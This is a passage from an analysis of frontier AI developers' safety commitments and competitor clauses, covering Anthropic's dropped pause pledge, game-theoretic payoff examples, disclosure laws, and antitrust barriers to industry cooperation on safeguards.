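### The argument over the pause commitment

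Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause caused a bigger argument than any clause in the table. Anthropic gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, the US government had moved slowly and put competitiveness first. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that more dangerous models would need.

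Anthropic considered defining those future protections loosely enough to comply easily, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also acknowledged that its existing protections were affordable and that the old policy had led it to build them. It therefore based its case for the rewrite on costs it expected later.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't have helped anyone by stopping training models. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were racing ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the company's safety policy, wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. But he accepted that people had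 easily come to believe that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this.

Critics including Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. For instance, someone might have turned down another job to join Anthropic because of its commitment to pause. He adds that he would normally study the exact wording of such a policy more closely, but the new one is built around flexibility.

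As Karnofsky says, the old commitment had an exception, set out in a footnote, but it applied only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic didn't claim that this had happened. In the new policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". So it gave up the commitment because of what it expected rivals to do later. It was entitled to change a voluntary policy, but the critics are right that this went further than using the exception.

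Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI supports parts of both positions. They credit policies like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a threshold had been reached, which is a good argument for the rewrite. But as long as Anthropic assesses its own compliance, more flexible rules make it harder for anyone else to show that it has broken them.

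The rewrite probably also makes rivals less confident in Anthropic's next commitment, because Anthropic dropped this one before its exception applied. That confidence matters because, in the earlier $400 million example, a firm would restrict only if it was at least about 57% confident that its rival would too.

### Has any company used its clause?

As of early December 2026, no company is known to have announced weaker safeguards under a competitor clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, which requires a public acknowledgement. It is weak evidence about Google DeepMind, and weaker still about companies that compare their models with available tools, which could make the comparison in internal tests without outsiders knowing.

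Anthropic came closest to having to apply its own clauses in November. In an amended share prospectus filed on the 10th, it announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

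It is unclear how this affects the three scenarios. The two that could require a delay apply to highly capable models that exist or soon will, while Anthropic met the threshold because of an expected trend. Even if its next model qualifies, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors were careful. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within a month, so a claim to a secure lead would be hard to defend. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

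Nine months after removing its commitment to pause, Anthropic conceded that it had reached one of its most important thresholds. This fits the argument that the old policy discouraged honesty, since a company can more readily admit that its work is dangerous if the admission doesn't force it to stop. But one case can't show that Anthropic would have kept quiet under the old policy.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also revealed a delay in training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

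The move was striking because the company had argued against acting alone. In June it had conceded that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In October, Mowshowitz took its prospectus to mean that it would give outside evaluators access but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

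In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as demonstrating principles he wants in legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The pause was therefore the company's choice and not a requirement of the appendix. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page two days later.

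*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed. But one day's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay, particularly before anyone knows how long it will last. Rivals also have little reason to count on the pause, because Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

### What the clauses encourage rivals to do

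A competitor clause can affect rivals' behaviour as well as respond to it. In the earlier $200 million example, suppose A has a clause like OpenAI's, and B knows that A will permanently remove its safeguards in the next round if B removes its own now.

B can then earn $120 million once and nothing afterward, or $80 million in every round if both keep restricting. Continuing to restrict is better for B if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The threat to relax could therefore keep a prisoner's dilemma from ending with no safeguards.

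OpenAI's threat to loosen its safeguards works only on a rival that would lose something as a result. A developer that gives away its weights and earns little from customers may not care whether OpenAI's models become more convenient. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival also lets a reckless rival keep some of its advantage. If OpenAI carried out the threat, the public would bear much of the harm, whereas a fine would fall on the company that had misbehaved.

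The promise to stay more protective prevents one kind of race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI blocks 90% of dangerous requests and a rival with the same clause blocks 80%. If OpenAI met the other conditions, it might drop to 81%. The rival couldn't then use its own clause, because OpenAI would still be slightly stricter, so the decline would stop there. But if a third company with no such clause blocked only 20%, the other two could lower their safeguards much further, and the condition about overall risk would be the main limit.

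Meta's test lets the least careful firm set the standard, because once one company releases a model that makes an attack possible, no later model can "uniquely enable" that attack. The first company to reach a dangerous ability therefore faces the strictest rule, while one that arrives a month later may avoid it. Microsoft's and Amazon's comparisons have the same effect, but more weakly. Under Google DeepMind's wording, two companies could each wait for the other to adopt a protection, so that neither does.

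Anthropic keeps its biology and chemistry protections regardless of what rivals do. If a rival removes its safeguards, Anthropic keeps its own and loses customers to that rival. This policy gives rivals no reason to be careful, but it also prevents them from leading Anthropic to lower its standards. An unconditional rule like this makes most sense when the protection costs little to maintain, as Anthropic has found with its current classifiers.

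The second of Anthropic's three scenarios rewards restraint. If A can credibly promise to do whatever B does, B can no longer gain $120 million by being the only firm not to restrict. B earns $80 million if both firms restrict and nothing if neither does, so it restricts. Anthropic's own promise is weaker, because a single careless competitor with a highly capable model releases Anthropic from its promise to all the careful ones.

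Cooperation would also make some safeguards cheaper. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their model weights against the strongest attackers not covered by a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to defend against each other, so each would face fewer capable attackers.

Only Anthropic's third scenario uses the most careful rival as the standard. If OpenAI found a way to halve successful jailbreaks at little cost, Anthropic would have to try to match it. If every developer had this rule, a good safeguard could spread through the industry without any developer having to go first at great expense. But the rule covers only affordable safeguards, and Anthropic can keep releasing models while it catches up.

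## Whether other developers follow, and what could bind them

Anthropic hoped from the start that rivals would copy its safety policy, which it calls a "race to the top". In February 2026, it reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies had built similar classifiers for biological weapons. Its thresholds had less influence. Anthropic had hoped that acknowledging that a model had reached one would prompt other companies and governments to act, but it saw only a little such action.

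Going first can be worthwhile if a rival is likely enough to follow. In the earlier $400 million example, A had to be 57% confident that B would restrict, because both firms chose at once. If A instead restricts openly, and B would never restrict unless A did, A gains $260 million if B follows, loses $160 million if B doesn't, and gets nothing by waiting. Leading is then worthwhile if the chance that B follows exceeds 38%. In the $200 million example, leading isn't worthwhile, because B earns more by taking A's customers than by following. If developers restrict after their rivals do, that suggests an assurance game, unless they are all responding to something else.

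### Who restricted what, and when

| Date | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Warns that its models will soon cross its High threshold in biology |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds a monitor for dangerous biology requests to o3 and o4-mini |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Applies its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and adds safeguards |
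| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has reached an early-warning level and adds safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity and starts a trusted access programme |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Keeps Claude Mythos Preview off general sale |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5 with cyber and biology classifiers |
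| June 2026 | OpenAI | Limits GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request |
| August 2026 | Z.ai | Holds back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks |
| November 2026 | Moonshot AI | Publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights after reducing its ability to build exploits |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) combines classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons with tighter security for model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their biology protections as a precaution within about ten weeks in the summer of 2025. OpenAI, for example, had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

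In cybersecurity, OpenAI's trusted access programme began two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic went further by keeping a model from the public. OpenAI's closest equivalent was GPT-5.6, which it first released only to a "small group of trusted partners", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The limit didn't last long, since businesses in Ramp's data were using GPT-5.6 Sol heavily by July.

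### Did Anthropic cause the others to act?

Developers train their models in similar ways, so the models tend to become dangerous at about the same time. Three months before Anthropic applied ASL-3, OpenAI forecast that it would cross its own biology threshold, and one month before, it introduced its first biology monitor. OpenAI would probably have added safeguards that summer whatever Anthropic did.

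Promises to governments explain much of the spread of safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of that month. Anthropic's policy had been public for 17 months by then, so the deadline explains the timing better than Anthropic's example does.

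Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the design of these policies, since most of them pair capability thresholds with safeguards, as Anthropic's did in 2023. It has also made safeguards easier for others to adopt by publishing its research on classifiers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical.

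A company that added strong safeguards while its model was clearly too weak to need them would probably be copying another developer. Most of the steps in the table came when a company's model was close to a threshold, so the company could have been acting on its own test results. Z.ai is harder to judge, because giving GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first looks a lot like Project Glasswing but was also an obvious precaution for a model that could attack networks.

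Rivals responded much faster to an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September 2026, calling on the industry to slow down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four of the biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But the essay and the endorsements may have had a common cause, since *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the consensus came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. Agreeing with an essay also required very little of the other companies.

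### Who did not follow

Few companies have copied one another's best commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores reflect what companies wrote down, so a company with a vague framework might still have good safeguards. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in revisions, without clearly explaining why.

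Z.ai signed the Seoul pledge but was missing from METR's list of companies with a published policy. DeepSeek and Moonshot had neither signed the pledge nor published a policy.

### What the laws require

The fines under California's SB 53 are far too small to change a firm's choice in the $200 million example, where it would take a fine of $40 million to make the firm match a rival and $180 million to make it restrict alone. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how strict it is. Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine as $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework and note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

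The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to promise little. A company that relaxes its safeguards under a competitor clause in its framework is presumably still complying.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. A draft federal bill takes the same approach. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework, issue a safety report before each new frontier model and report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

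Disclosure laws could help in an assurance game, though not in a prisoner's dilemma. A published framework backed by a penalty for breaking it is better evidence of what a rival will do than a blog post is.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks as well as report them. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to put safeguards in place and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories can protect similar models quite differently.

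The maximum EU fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $6 billion in revenue, 3% is $180 million, which in the example is enough for a company that restricts alone to about break even. But that assumes the company is certain to pay the maximum. If it expects only a one in four chance of that, it would need $24 billion in revenue for the expected fine to be $180 million.

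A developer can't satisfy the Code simply by pointing to a rival with weaker safeguards. It can skip some testing, such as outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. But it must have good information about the reference model and no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. An unrestricted model that could help someone make a biological weapon shouldn't qualify as a reference model.

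Meta refused to sign the Code, though the AI Act applies to it anyway.

### When a government limits releases

If a government holds back both firms' models, neither can take the other's customers, which removes the $100 million switching loss from the payoff tables. If it holds back only one firm's models, that firm bears the whole loss. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied only to Anthropic, while OpenAI could still sell its existing models.

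The request to limit GPT-5.6 gave OpenAI roughly the same obligation that Anthropic had taken on voluntarily with Mythos Preview. Limiting both companies' models also makes them harder to distil. Suppose three American companies have equally capable models, and two sell only to vetted partners. A Chinese developer can still train on answers from the third, so the other two lose sales while doing little to prevent distillation.

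Just Security describes a similar problem with government testing. Under an executive order, the government asks developers to submit new frontier models for a voluntary review 30 days before release, and earlier reports suggested it had considered 90 days. A company that offered the extra 60 days alone would give its rivals a two-month advantage, even if every company would accept a 90-day period that applied to all of them.

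A compulsory review would solve that problem but might not stop a dangerous release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the rule would be almost meaningless if the agency were understaffed. The paper suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself instead of waiting for a private assessment industry to develop.

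### Pacts and inspections

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, relies on voluntary promises. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

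Nobody pays a fine for breaking the Paris Call, so it can't solve a prisoner's dilemma between firms. It could help in an assurance game, mainly through the testing. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B restricts its model, but A needs 57% to restrict its own. An inspector passes a working safeguard 95% of the time and wrongly passes a missing one 10% of the time. If B passes, A's confidence rises to about 86%, and A restricts. But a developer could switch off its classifier the next day, so the inspector would have to keep checking.

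In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of mutual inspection, in which each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees the restriction to public models as a shortcoming, because a rival that gets a model only after its release can't warn about a danger beforehand.

The Frontier Model Forum lets its members share information, and they include Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call. But no startups belong to it, and neither does SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Public institutes such as AISI and CAISI are better placed to inspect all developers. They have already tested models from several countries, and CAISI has compared developers' public safeguards on sensitive biology questions. To support a pact, they would also need to check that safeguards stay on and that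 each company vets its trusted users properly.

### When a safety agreement could break antitrust law

The most direct way out of a prisoner's dilemma is a binding contract, but US antitrust law may forbid one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn the worst kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, "per se", meaning without weighing their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

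If two developers agree to delay their models, customers get fewer products, which looks like restricting output. Felstead examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how they arrange it:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides independently to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
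| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal restriction of output |
| Each developer agrees with the same outside auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests might persuade a court to use the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None |

Agreements on everyday safeguards probably carry less antitrust risk. Developers that shared jailbreaks or ran joint tests would have a good case under the rule of reason. A common standard for how hard classifiers should be to bypass would resemble ordinary technical standard-setting. But if developers agreed that none of their models would answer questions about virology, they would be withholding something biologists want to buy, and a court might see that as restricting output.

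Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent courts from accepting benefits such as safety as an excuse for harm to competition.

Even a small chance of losing in court can make cooperation unattractive, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. In the $400 million example, A earns $260 million if both firms restrict and $140 million if only B does, so cooperating is worth an extra $120 million. Suppose A has a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit over the agreement, and its customers' losses are $200 million. A would then risk paying $600 million, an expected cost of $120 million, which cancels the entire gain from cooperating.

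Four subscribers to AI services filed such a lawsuit on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making a deal to slow development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs, who hope to represent subscribers nationwide, argue that a slowdown reduces the value of what they pay for. They don't object to each company slowing down on its own.

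The plaintiffs rely heavily on the executives' public statements, but they will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Four executives could each favour slowing down without any of them committing to it. Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and suggested that the US government mediate such talks, or at least enable them.

### Proposals to change the antitrust rules

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to protect such cooperation. The bill would let companies share information about specified dangers, including biological and cyber weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's release, use or training if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the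 planned restriction. They would not need the department's approval.

If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing one of those dangers. That could be difficult, because many safeguards also benefit the companies commercially. An agreement to block distillation, for example, keeps dangerous abilities from spreading but also protects the companies from cheaper competitors. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger.

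Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests instead amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research. The act guarantees qualifying projects a rule-of-reason analysis and can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add an exception to that exclusion for temporary, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers. In the lawsuit example, the limit on damages would cut the expected cost from $120 million to $40 million, so cooperating would again be worthwhile.

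The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without Congress by publishing guidance. They withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. But Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, and that guidance from federal agencies doesn't stop private lawsuits. (The article's authors gave input on the Senate bill and support it.)

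Cybersecurity offers a precedent for addressing antitrust concerns about cooperation between companies. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed an explicit exemption the following year.

Most of the experts on the Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed a new exemption, and many preferred guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

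The government has been suspicious too. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

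These suspicions are reasonable, since large developers would profit from an agreement that slowed smaller ones. But they apply much more to a general slowdown than to an agreement to share jailbreaks or keep biology classifiers switched on. Congress could protect narrow cooperation on safeguards and leave decisions about the pace of development to regulators.

### An open-weight developer in another country

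American disclosure laws might not apply in full to a Chinese developer planning to publish the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks. California's strictest duties and the draft federal bill cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and DeepSeek earned about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026.

The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that offer models in Europe, and its exemptions for open-weight models don't extend to the most capable ones. The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For DeepSeek it would be €15 million, because 3% of its revenue would be less than $4 million a year. A developer with few customers or assets in Europe could refuse to pay, and even if it paid, the weights would stay in circulation.

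Anyone can test a model once its weights are public, but by then it's too late to stop the release. Open-weight developers can allow testing beforehand, as Z.ai did in its two weeks with security partners. If an institute found a serious danger in that time, it could ask the developer to reduce the relevant ability, as Moonshot reduced its model's ability with exploits, but it couldn't require the developer to do so.

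American companies can try to delay such a model by making theirs harder to distil. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that distillation had helped cut the US lead from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. A developer can spread its requests across several suppliers, so companies need to compare suspicious accounts and patterns of use to catch distillation. Meserole said that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter it.

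An antitrust exemption would do most to make restriction worthwhile by letting developers act together against distillation. If joint action lengthened Chinese developers' lag from five months to eight, restricting a model would keep its most dangerous abilities from attackers for three more months. The gain would be smaller if most of Chinese developers' progress comes from their own research.

Only the developer's own government can reliably prevent the release. The employees' July petition asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, and Axios reports that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. The US and Chinese governments have more reason than their companies to prefer joint restriction. A developer may bear little of the harm from an attack on a hospital, but its government has to answer for every hospital in the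 country, and criminals can use a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals too. So far, though, the White House has been more worried about losing the US lead over China, and President Trump has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.
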